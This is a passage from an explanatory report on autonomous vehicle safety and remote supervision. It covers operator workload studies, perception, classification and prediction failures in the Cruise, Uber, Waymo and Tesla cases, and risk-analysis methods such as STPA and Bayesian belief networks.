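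Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Each participant had one of four levels of help. The most basic was a table of times and targets, and the next was a graphical timeline. The third also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. At the most automated level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

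Loss of situation awareness caused by far the most waiting. On average, aircraft waited 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on one and 35 seconds in a queue. Including these delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The reduction was 36% even when the computer fired the weapons itself.

The version that recommended schedule changes worked badly under pressure. Participants became absorbed in removing the busy periods it predicted and missed aircraft that needed them immediately. In the moving-boxes game, students who queued up future tasks had similar difficulty when the automation failed.

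These figures are rough. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the number of seconds lost would not apply to a real control room. The researchers also counted any time when an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing as lost awareness, although the operator might have noticed the problem and been deciding what to do. The experiment gives good reason to include waiting in any estimate of capacity, but it does not justify subtracting a standard 36%.

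Waymo's published staffing works out at about 43 vehicles per assistant. By the simple formula, if a car needs half a minute of help at a time, it must run for at least 21 minutes between requests (42 × 0.5). That is plausible for a car that does its own driving, and the real requirement is lower because some of the 3,000 cars will be parked. But if something made every car need help every five minutes, each assistant could handle only 11 cars (5/0.5 + 1), and Waymo would have too few assistants.

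The formula never gives fewer than one vehicle per operator, because even a vehicle that needs constant attention has a neglect time of zero, which gives a result of one. But at Nogales, one pilot could not manage one aircraft after his console froze. The flight manual called for a technician to take the camera operator's place and help the pilot with the checklist, but the pilot moved to the second console himself. The National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that a backup pilot, or someone who could provide the same level of safety, be readily available on every flight.

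## What does the machine itself fail to notice or understand?

Remote operators depend on what a vehicle's software detects, and that software can fail at each of the three levels of situation awareness that Endsley described for people. It can miss an object (perception), misinterpret it (comprehension) or forecast its movement wrongly (projection). It can also keep running without detecting that its sensors or knowledge have become inadequate.

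### Perception: objects that go missing

Detection software turns sensor data into a list of possible objects, gives each a confidence score and discards those that score below a threshold. Suppose the harbour ferry's camera software analyses ten images a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 images. If it finds a swimmer who isn't there in one image out of 10,000, the ferry will stop for nothing about 29 times a day. Engineers can prevent most of these stops by raising the threshold, but the software will then discard real swimmers with low scores.

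Designers of an autonomous ferry could require its software to find a swimmer in several images before the ferry reacts. If the software misses a swimmer in 10% of images, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing her in ten images in a row is one in ten billion. But ten images taken within a second are nearly identical, so sunlight glittering on the water around her head may cause the software to miss her in all ten.

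A person can also disappear from view at a critical moment. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before it hit her.

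The taxi lost track of the woman after the impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body, apart from her legs, was outside the view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The taxi ran over her with its left wheel before stopping.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her as a person. Exponent found no fault in the sensors, so an engineer who checked only whether they worked and where they pointed would have missed the problem.

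Tracking software can keep an object in its model of the scene for a while after the sensors lose it, and designers have to choose how long. If the ferry's software deletes a swimmer after half a second without detecting her, she drops out of the model when the first wave hides her. With a limit of five minutes, the ferry may keep avoiding empty water long after the lifeboat has picked her up.

### Comprehension: the wrong label

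The Cruise software also classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car had stopped and could have stayed where it was, but because of this classification it started to pull over to the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

Classification software usually gives an object a score for each type it can recognize and picks the type with the highest score. If "vehicle" scores 41% and "bicycle" 39%, a slight change in the image can switch the label to "bicycle". Such switches do little harm if the rest of the system treats the label as provisional. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when it does not.

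On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo with experimental driving software and a human supervisor killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), so the sensors did not miss her in the dark. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

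A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so it is not surprising that the software changed its label a few times. The fatal weakness was how it handled her track at each change.

### Projection: a wrong forecast of what comes next

To estimate an object's velocity, software needs at least two positions and the time between them:

velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them.

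According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash log, the Uber software restarted its tracking each time it changed the woman's classification, so it did not register that she was moving into the car's path. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than the width of two traffic lanes. The sensors had recorded much of that movement, but the software discarded it with each new classification.

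About 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely and avoid her. At 40 miles per hour, for example, a car covers 21 metres in 1.2 seconds but needs about 23 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly at 7 metres per second squared. In 5.6 seconds it covers 100 metres, which leaves plenty of room to stop.

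In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before. The Uber software followed that order too strictly, because its forecast of the pedestrian's path depended on how it had classified her. An object moving sideways into the lane at walking pace is dangerous whatever it is. If the software had kept a single track of her movement each time it relabelled her, it could have forecast the collision without a final classification.

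Even a correct velocity gives only a rough forecast, because people react to one another. A common measure is time to collision, the distance between two objects divided by their closing speed. If the ferry is 60 metres from a kayak and closing at 3 metres per second, the time to collision is 20 seconds. But the kayaker may stop to let the ferry pass, or paddle hard to get across first. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that such physics-based measures are not enough for human-like judgement of risk, because they leave out knowledge of how road users interact. Developers therefore add software that predicts others' intentions. These predictions can be wrong, and the software can also change how the vehicle itself behaves.

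### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. Since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

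In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then computed that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. They did this because of a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

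The cars could detect the bus, recognise it and stop for it, and still break the law because they wrongly predicted what it would do next. The priority rule was sensible by itself, and the new prediction method may have been better on average, but combining them created a hazard, as Perrow's theory of complex interactions would suggest.

Waymo corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and reported the change in December by filing a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents in that city alone, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office. Topka also asks whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

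The violations continued after the correction, and in at least one of them a remote assistant gave the car the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on that incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. It sent a question to its remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

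The assistant was in Michigan and was asked what the picture showed, so the concern Senator Markey's office had raised, that Waymo's assistants abroad may not know American traffic rules, cannot explain this mistake. The NTSB has not yet said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. Its investigation has since grown to include an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, the safety engineer, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

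On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

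NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the correction does not establish that the correction had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while incidents could accumulate afterwards for much longer. If, to use invented numbers, there were 12 incidents in the two months before the correction and 20 in the ten months after it, most would have come after, yet the monthly rate would have dropped from 6 to 2. The real rates are unknown because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

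Waymo's figure is also limited, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and issues one, and because the months since March include the summer holidays. The later incidents show that the correction did not remove every cause. NHTSA is now trying to identify the remaining causes, and a mistake by an assistant would be a different problem from a mistaken prediction.

### When the system does not register its own limits

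The Waymo car in Austin at least detected that it was unsure about the bus and needed help. Software that cannot detect its own uncertainty will carry on as if nothing were wrong.

Many classifiers turn their raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If the score for class i is zᵢ, its share is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all the classes).

Suppose the ferry's software can label objects only as "buoy", "vessel" or "swimmer", and its camera picks up a child on an inflatable mattress, which was in none of the training images. The software gives the object a score of 4 for "buoy", 1 for "vessel" and 0 for "swimmer", which the formula converts to shares of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The 94% means only that the object looks more like a buoy than like the other two classes. Because the formula has to divide 100% among the available classes, an unfamiliar object can get a very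 confident label.

Engineers call a system overconfident if it is right less often than its percentages imply, for example if only 80% of its "94%" labels are correct. They can measure this on test images and adjust the percentages, but the adjustment is reliable only for similar images. Fog, a new kind of boat or a scratched lens can make the percentages wrong again. Schneider and colleagues add that engineers have no complete specification to check a trained neural network against and lack adequate ways to analyse what it has learned.

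Overconfidence also spreads when software combines several sensors. A standard method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose the ferry is really about 30 metres from the quay. Its camera measures 30 metres with a typical error of 3, and a faulty radar measures 50 metres with a typical error of 10. With correct weights, the combined estimate is

(50/100 + 30/9) / (1/100 + 1/9) ≈ 32 metres.

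If the software still uses the radar's normal error of 1 metre, the estimate becomes (50/1 + 30/9) / (1/1 + 1/9) = 48 metres. The ferry then approaches the quay much too fast, although its camera correctly measured 30 metres. More sensors help only if the system can detect when one of them has become unreliable.

An autonomous vehicle can be wrong about its own state as well as its surroundings. Exponent found that the Cruise taxi also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb when it set off to pull over.

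### Can a Tesla tell when it cannot see?

Engineering Analysis EA26002 is a US investigation into this kind of failure in FSD, Tesla's supervised driving system, which relies on cameras to detect the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when conditions such as glare have degraded the camera images too much, and to warn the driver.

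NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility, and had identified nine, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

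Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

A driver needs a warning about fog or low sun even when she can see it herself, because she does not know how much fog the cameras can work in. If the car keeps driving smoothly, she will naturally assume that they are working well enough. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in July 2026 that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

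In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers tend to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The same trade-off affects the detection software. NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether the software missed more real hazards as a result.

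Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles with the system, whether or not it is known to have failed in them, according to Digital Trends. Nobody outside Tesla can work out how often it fails, because NHTSA has only now asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the case or that Tesla had issued a recall over it.

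### Why a safe stop can be dangerous

When an autonomous system detects that it has reached its limits, it usually seeks a minimal risk condition. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn that stopping is not always the safest response. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours until employees moved them. Thieme and colleagues suggest that the cars might have caused less disruption by driving to a parking space before stopping. That September, another robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes.

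A year later, the Cruise taxi did something very similar. It had already stopped, but then headed for a better spot at the side of the road while a woman was under the car. After most minor collisions, moving over would have helped other traffic.

The choice between stopping in place and pulling over can be written as a comparison of expected harm. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car or caught against it, H the harm of dragging that person, and S the harm of leaving the car in the lane. If pulling over removes S entirely, it is the better choice only when

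q × H < S.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a while, the car should pull over only when the probability of dragging someone is below 0.1%. No reasonable estimate would be that low after an unexplained impact when a pedestrian has just disappeared from in front of the car. By classifying the impact as a side collision, the software in effect set the probability close to zero.

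Choosing the right minimal risk condition requires situation awareness, which the system may have just lost. If the Cruise taxi had been able to recognize that pulling over was dangerous, it would probably also have detected that it had hit a person.

A Waymo car responded differently after a collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. It was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but still hit a child near an elementary school. The NTSB reports that the car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child stood up and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the side of the road. The car blocked the lane for a time, but it was more important to find out where the child was before moving it.

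Remote help did not prevent the dragging in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2024), an extensive investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening. A remote assistant can correct a wrong stop only if the car waits long enough for someone to look, and Cruise's car moved off on its own.

### Will better models and more data remove these errors?

Developers have good reasons to expect improvement. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the mistake by monitoring the fleet, and the company corrected all 3,067 affected cars within two weeks of starting. Human drivers mostly don't learn from each other's mistakes in this way. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is strong evidence that software trained and corrected like this can handle most of what happens on the streets where it drives.

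In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, Tesla says FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, about 206 million miles a day, the fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in ten billion miles about every seven weeks.

The opposing argument, that rare situations never run out, depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs once per 100 million miles. A car meets an unusual situation ten times per million miles on average. The chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after N miles is e^(−N/100 million). After 300 million miles, the fleet has not yet met about 5% of the kinds, and it meets a new kind about 0.5 times per million miles.

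Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs once per ten billion miles. A car still meets an unusual situation ten times per million miles, but after 300 million miles 97% of the kinds have not yet occurred. The table compares the two cases.

| Miles driven by the fleet | New kinds met per million miles: 1,000 kinds | New kinds met per million miles: 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
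| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 300 million | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| 10 billion | Almost 0 | 3.7 |

Nobody knows which column is closer to real roads. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a good model can often handle a new situation that resembles ones it has met. It also assumes that a fleet learns from everything it meets, which is too optimistic because somebody has to notice each event, record it and label it correctly. NHTSA reports that limits in Tesla's own data and labelling prevented it from identifying even crashes uniformly.

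Waymo's recent problems give the sceptics some support. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in spring 2026, and that others did so in May despite new restrictions on freeway driving. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo car detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. If that account is right, the car noticed and understood the danger but then made the wrong decision, so more data on what floods look like would not have helped much.

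However, most of the failures in this section did not involve rare situations. Pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks, school buses stop every weekday, and NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common. Only the Cruise collision was unusual. The errors also call for different remedies. Resetting a pedestrian's track whenever her label changes is a design mistake that engineers can remove completely once they know about it. Glare is a limit of the sensor, so a model can make better use of a poor image but can't recover a vehicle that the camera failed to record.

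Updates can also introduce errors. The school-bus violations began with a change to Waymo's prediction software, so miles driven with the earlier version were little help in predicting them. Better models and more data will probably keep reducing the total number of crashes, but the evidence does not show that they will eliminate this kind of error. Each new version, city and type of road can introduce new errors while engineers are still fixing old ones.

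### Which of these errors would a person have made?

When the car's software in Tempe detected that the woman had a bicycle, it lost track of which way she was walking. A person who had been watching her probably wouldn't have made that error, but a human driver might not have seen her until the last moment because it was dark. The car's supervisor was no help, as police determined that she was watching a television programme.

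The dragging in San Francisco is another error that few people would make. IoT World Today quotes the finding that an alert and attentive driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. It is less clear that such a driver could have avoided hitting the woman, since the Nissan had knocked her into the car's path. The Nissan's human driver also left the scene, in what Axios calls a hit-and-run.

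Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Most human offenders are presumably in a hurry or not paying attention. It would be odd for a human driver to stop properly, wait, and then drive past the children as a courtesy to the bus driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD often gave no warning that visibility was too poor for its cameras until it was too late for the driver to react. Human drivers also crash in fog and low sun, often because they fail to slow down, but a dazzled driver knows it at once and can squint, lower the visor or brake.

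## How can these risks be found and estimated before an accident?

Waymo corrected how its cars respond to school buses only after the cars had illegally passed several. Engineers would rather find such faults by analysing a design, and two long-established methods help. In failure modes and effects analysis, they consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. Both methods suit components such as pumps and valves, but they can miss accidents in which no component fails.

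### Why checking each part is not enough

Traditional analysis divides a system into parts, examines each one separately and combines the results. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same in the system as they do alone and have no feedback loops between them, and if analysts can examine the interactions two at a time. These conditions hold for an aircraft's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts, but often not for its safety.

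One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This noise was normal, yet nobody had included it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analyst could have listed "false touchdown signal" as a possible sensor failure, but she would have recognised the danger only if she knew what software was running when the legs unfolded.

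Leveson and Thomas also describe a day when rental cars halted ferries in Washington State. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars ashore. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, and neither company had an obvious reason to analyse the other's equipment.

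The probability of a software failure is also hard to estimate. Pumps wear out, so the records of 1,000 similar pumps are good evidence of how often the next one will fail. Software does not wear out, and a design error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts have to treat failures as random to assign them probabilities, and argue that neither software nor people fit this assumption.

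How often the dangerous conditions arise can be random. The harbour ferry's rule to ignore small floating objects might do no harm in 10,000 daily crossings if nobody swims in the channel, but fail on nearly every search for a swimmer. The failure rate from the crossings would be accurate, but it wouldn't help predict failures in a search. Past performance is still useful evidence when the software, the mission and the surroundings stay much the same.

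### STPA on a ferry with an operator ashore

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that looks for inadequate control, whether or not a component fails. It could be applied, for example, to a ferry that an operator ashore steers by radio. She can start or stop its propellers, and software on board carries out her commands and returns video and position data.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as injury to a person or damage to a vessel, and then the hazards that could lead to them. These hazards include the propellers turning close to a person in the water (H1) and the ferry coming too close to the shore or another vessel (H2). Each hazard implies a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint might be that the propellers must not turn when anyone is within 10 metres.

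Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The operator commands the software, which commands the motors. The ferry company sits above the operator because it sets working hours and procedures. The diagram can already expose a problem, for example if no arrow shows the propellers' actual speed being reported back to the operator.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, which the table applies to the command "stop the propellers".

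| How the command can be unsafe | Example on the ferry | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The operator leaves the propellers turning with a swimmer beside the hull | H1 |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | She stops them while the current is carrying the ferry towards a moored boat | H2 |
| It comes too early or too late | She stops them after the swimmer has reached the stern | H1 |
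| It lasts too short or too long a time | The software restarts them before the swimmer is clear | H1 |

The examples rule out a simple instruction to stop whenever in doubt, because stopping prevents one hazard and can cause the other.

The last step is to work out why a person or program might give each unsafe command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) includes a diagram of a controller with a "process model", a set of beliefs that it forms from feedback and uses to choose its actions. In software, a belief is a stored value, such as the lander's record that it was on the ground. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) uses the same diagram to describe a pilot whose automatic throttle stayed at idle as the aircraft sank below its approach path. Analysts can therefore put a false belief in the same place in the analysis whether a person or a program holds it.

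On the ferry, the operator might leave the propellers running because the video has frozen on a picture of empty water. Or she might send the stop command and see "stopped" on her screen even though the radio link dropped the message. The software might restart the propellers because a wave has hidden the swimmer and the software now records the water as clear. A motor might also fail to respond even when the operator and the software both have correct information. The analyst can turn these scenarios into design requirements, such as that the screen must show the propellers' measured speed and the age of the picture.

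STPA could have revealed the problem that caused the Predator B crash near Nogales, where transferring control to the second console was dangerous if its lever was in the middle position. The danger is easy to see in hindsight, but before the crash an analyst would have had to include the camera operator's lever position among the conditions that mattered to the pilot.

### Hazards in functions that work as designed

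ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns functions that work as designed but are not good enough for some situation. Schneider and colleagues likewise count limited sensor range, alongside component failures, among the internal risks that an autonomous system has to handle.

Suppose the ferry travels at 4 metres per second, its software takes 2 seconds to respond to a swimmer, and it can slow down at 0.2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then

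4 × 2 + 4² / (2 × 0.2) = 8 + 40 = 48 metres.

The ferry can stop in time if its camera can detect a swimmer's head at 60 metres in calm water. But if small waves reduce that range to 35 metres, the ferry cannot stop in time, even though its camera, software and motors all meet their specifications. It would have to slow to about 3.3 metres per second to be able to stop within 35 metres.

This kind of analysis pairs each known limitation with conditions that could make it dangerous, such as waves, glare or a use the designers did not intend. Tests on the water can then reveal conditions that nobody had thought of. The US investigation into whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility concerns the same kind of hazard, because the sun can dazzle cameras that have no fault.

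### Analysing human and machine decisions together

An operator and a machine can each make reasonable decisions and still work badly together. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a way to look for such problems early in a design. They build on earlier work that describes a person and a machine as two linked decision cycles, each with four steps: observe, orient (interpret the information), decide and act. The two cycles may run at different speeds.

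The analyst draws both cycles and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, she goes through a general list of possible failures and adapts it to the system. Then she traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For information that the machine gives a person, the list includes six questions about the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
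- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a small change in the input change the output a lot?
- Does the machine take account of uncertainty, and report its own?
- Does it degrade gracefully near the edge of its operational design domain?

The analyst also asks whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it or ignores it.

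Their worked example is an invented AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time, perhaps because small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order. If this happens often, he may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it.

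The ferry could have the same problem. Suppose its software keeps switching between advising the operator to pass ahead of a kayak and advising her to pass behind it, because each new estimate of the kayak's position differs from the last by a metre. If she needs five seconds to assess a recommendation and a new one arrives every two seconds, she will never finish assessing one. An engineer who checked each recommendation separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

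Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and an invented example cannot show whether their method finds problems that STPA would miss. The two methods overlap a lot, since both would lead an analyst to late information and false beliefs. Their method mainly adds questions about how AI output can go wrong, which STPA's four kinds of unsafe command cover in less detail.

### From a list of causes to a probability

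An STPA may produce hundreds of scenarios without showing which matter most. Utne and colleagues describe this lack of priorities as a current challenge for the method. A Bayesian belief network is one way to estimate how much each cause matters. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences. Each factor has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the factors that influence it.

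Consider an invented network for an underwater vehicle. An anomaly occurs on 5% of missions, and the operator's situation awareness is adequate 70% of the time. If an anomaly occurs, recovery fails in 5% of cases with adequate awareness and 60% without it. The probability of losing the vehicle on a mission is

0.05 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.01075, or about 1.1%.

If better training and displays raised the chance of adequate awareness to 90%, the risk would be 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 0.00525, or about 0.5%. This would halve the risk without making the vehicle more reliable.

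The calculation assumes that anomalies and poor awareness occur independently. Suppose rough weather tends to cause both, so that awareness is adequate in only 40% of anomalies. The risk then rises to 0.05 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.60) = 1.9%. The analyst can represent this by adding weather to the network, with arrows to both anomalies and awareness, but has to identify such shared causes first.

The same probabilities also give the chance that awareness was inadequate if the vehicle is lost. With the original figures, that chance is 0.18 / 0.215, or about 84%. The figure does not prove that inadequate awareness caused the loss, since recovery sometimes fails even when awareness is adequate.

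### A network for operators and underwater vehicles

In *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, Thieme and Utne (2017) built a much larger network to estimate how well operators and an underwater vehicle work together. It has 24 factors, 15 of which are inputs. The final factor, "human autonomy collaboration performance", is either adequate or inadequate.

The factors form two main branches. The machine's performance depends on its situation awareness and the reliability of its autonomous functions. The operators' performance depends on their situation awareness, trust, workload, fatigue, training, experience, reaction time and procedures. Several of these operator factors influence one another. The level of autonomy determines how much weight each branch gets.

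Thieme and Utne had too little data to estimate all the probabilities directly, so they used templates. If a factor with a strong influence is in its worst state, the factor it affects has a 90% chance of being in its worst state too, a 9% chance of being in the middle state and a 1% chance of being in the best. For a weak influence, the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. When several factors affect the same factor, the model takes a weighted average in which a strong influence counts three times as much as a weak one.

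For example, suppose the vehicle's functions have middling reliability and its situation awareness is low. The template for strong influences assigns a 5% chance of poor machine performance to middling reliability and a 90% chance to low situation awareness. The two factors have equal weights, so the model averages these figures to get 47.5%.

The case study concerns a REMUS 100, a small underwater vehicle that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology uses for surveys. The inputs come from ratings by two of the vehicle's operators, published information, and the researchers' assumptions. The researchers placed the vehicle at level 7 on a ten-level scale of autonomy, which gives the machine's performance a weight of 65% and the operators' performance 35%.

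In the model, the probability of inadequate collaboration was 28.5%. It would fall to 4.9% if every adjustable input were in its best state and rise to 76.6% if all were in their worst. These figures are not the chance of losing the vehicle, because the model omits the weather and much of the hardware, and poor collaboration does not always ruin a mission.

Thieme and Utne also changed the inputs one at a time. The table shows how much each improvement would reduce the probability of inadequate collaboration.

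| Input moved to its best state | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reliability of autonomous functions | 7.1 |
| Operators' training | 5.8 |
| Operators' experience | 5.3 |
| Vehicle's situation awareness | 4.4 |
| Communication between operators | 0 |

According to the study, the university could improve collaboration most with better-trained, more experienced operators and more reliable, more aware vehicles. The advice about operators may be out of date, because the ratings were made when the laboratory had completed only 12 missions.

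The model's treatment of communication is harder to accept. Communication matters little in the model, but this result mostly repeats an assumption, because Thieme and Utne had already given the operators' whole branch a weight of only 35%. They expected such factors to matter little at a high level of autonomy, and they take the result as a sign that the model reflects reality.

Reliability is an uncertain input, and it has a larger effect than any of these improvements. In an earlier data set, operators of REMUS 100 vehicles had aborted 14.8% of missions, but the data did not give the exact reasons. Thieme and Utne therefore assumed that reliability was most likely middling, meaning between 95% and 99%. If faulty functions had caused all the aborted missions, reliability would be about 85%, which the model classes as low. Its tables would then put the probability of inadequate collaboration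 close to one half. The university would do well to find out why those missions were aborted before spending money based on the 28.5% figure.

### Turning an STPA into a risk model that runs during a voyage

Analysts often choose the factors in a Bayesian network by judgement, with no set procedure. Utne and colleagues propose deriving them from an STPA. Their example is an uncrewed ship supervised from shore, and they focus on the software that updates its planned track. The safety constraint is that a zone around the ship must stay free of obstacles.

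They identify four unsafe outcomes. The software may choose a track that brings an obstacle into the zone, fail to update the track, update it too late, or choose a safe track that the ship does not follow. They develop seven scenarios for an unsafe track. In one, the software mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way.

Each stage of the STPA becomes a layer of the network. The hazard is the final node, and the unsafe control actions point to it. Each scenario becomes a factor that influences one of those actions, and its causes, such as traffic density and visibility, become the inputs.

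The analyst then reconsiders the arrows. Mistaking an iceberg for a ship is dangerous because it leads to a wrong prediction of what the obstacle will do, so the arrow from classification goes to prediction, not directly to the unsafe track. Dense traffic makes other vessels easier to miss and harder to predict, and leaves fewer safe routes, so traffic density has arrows to all three factors. The network can therefore account for a busy channel causing several problems at once.

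Utne and colleagues show how to build the model's structure but leave the probabilities for later. Filling them in would take a lot of work. For example, whether the ship has a safe route available depends on traffic density (three states), the width of the safe area (three), the ship's manoeuvrability (two) and the weather (five). This factor alone needs a probability for each of 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 combinations.

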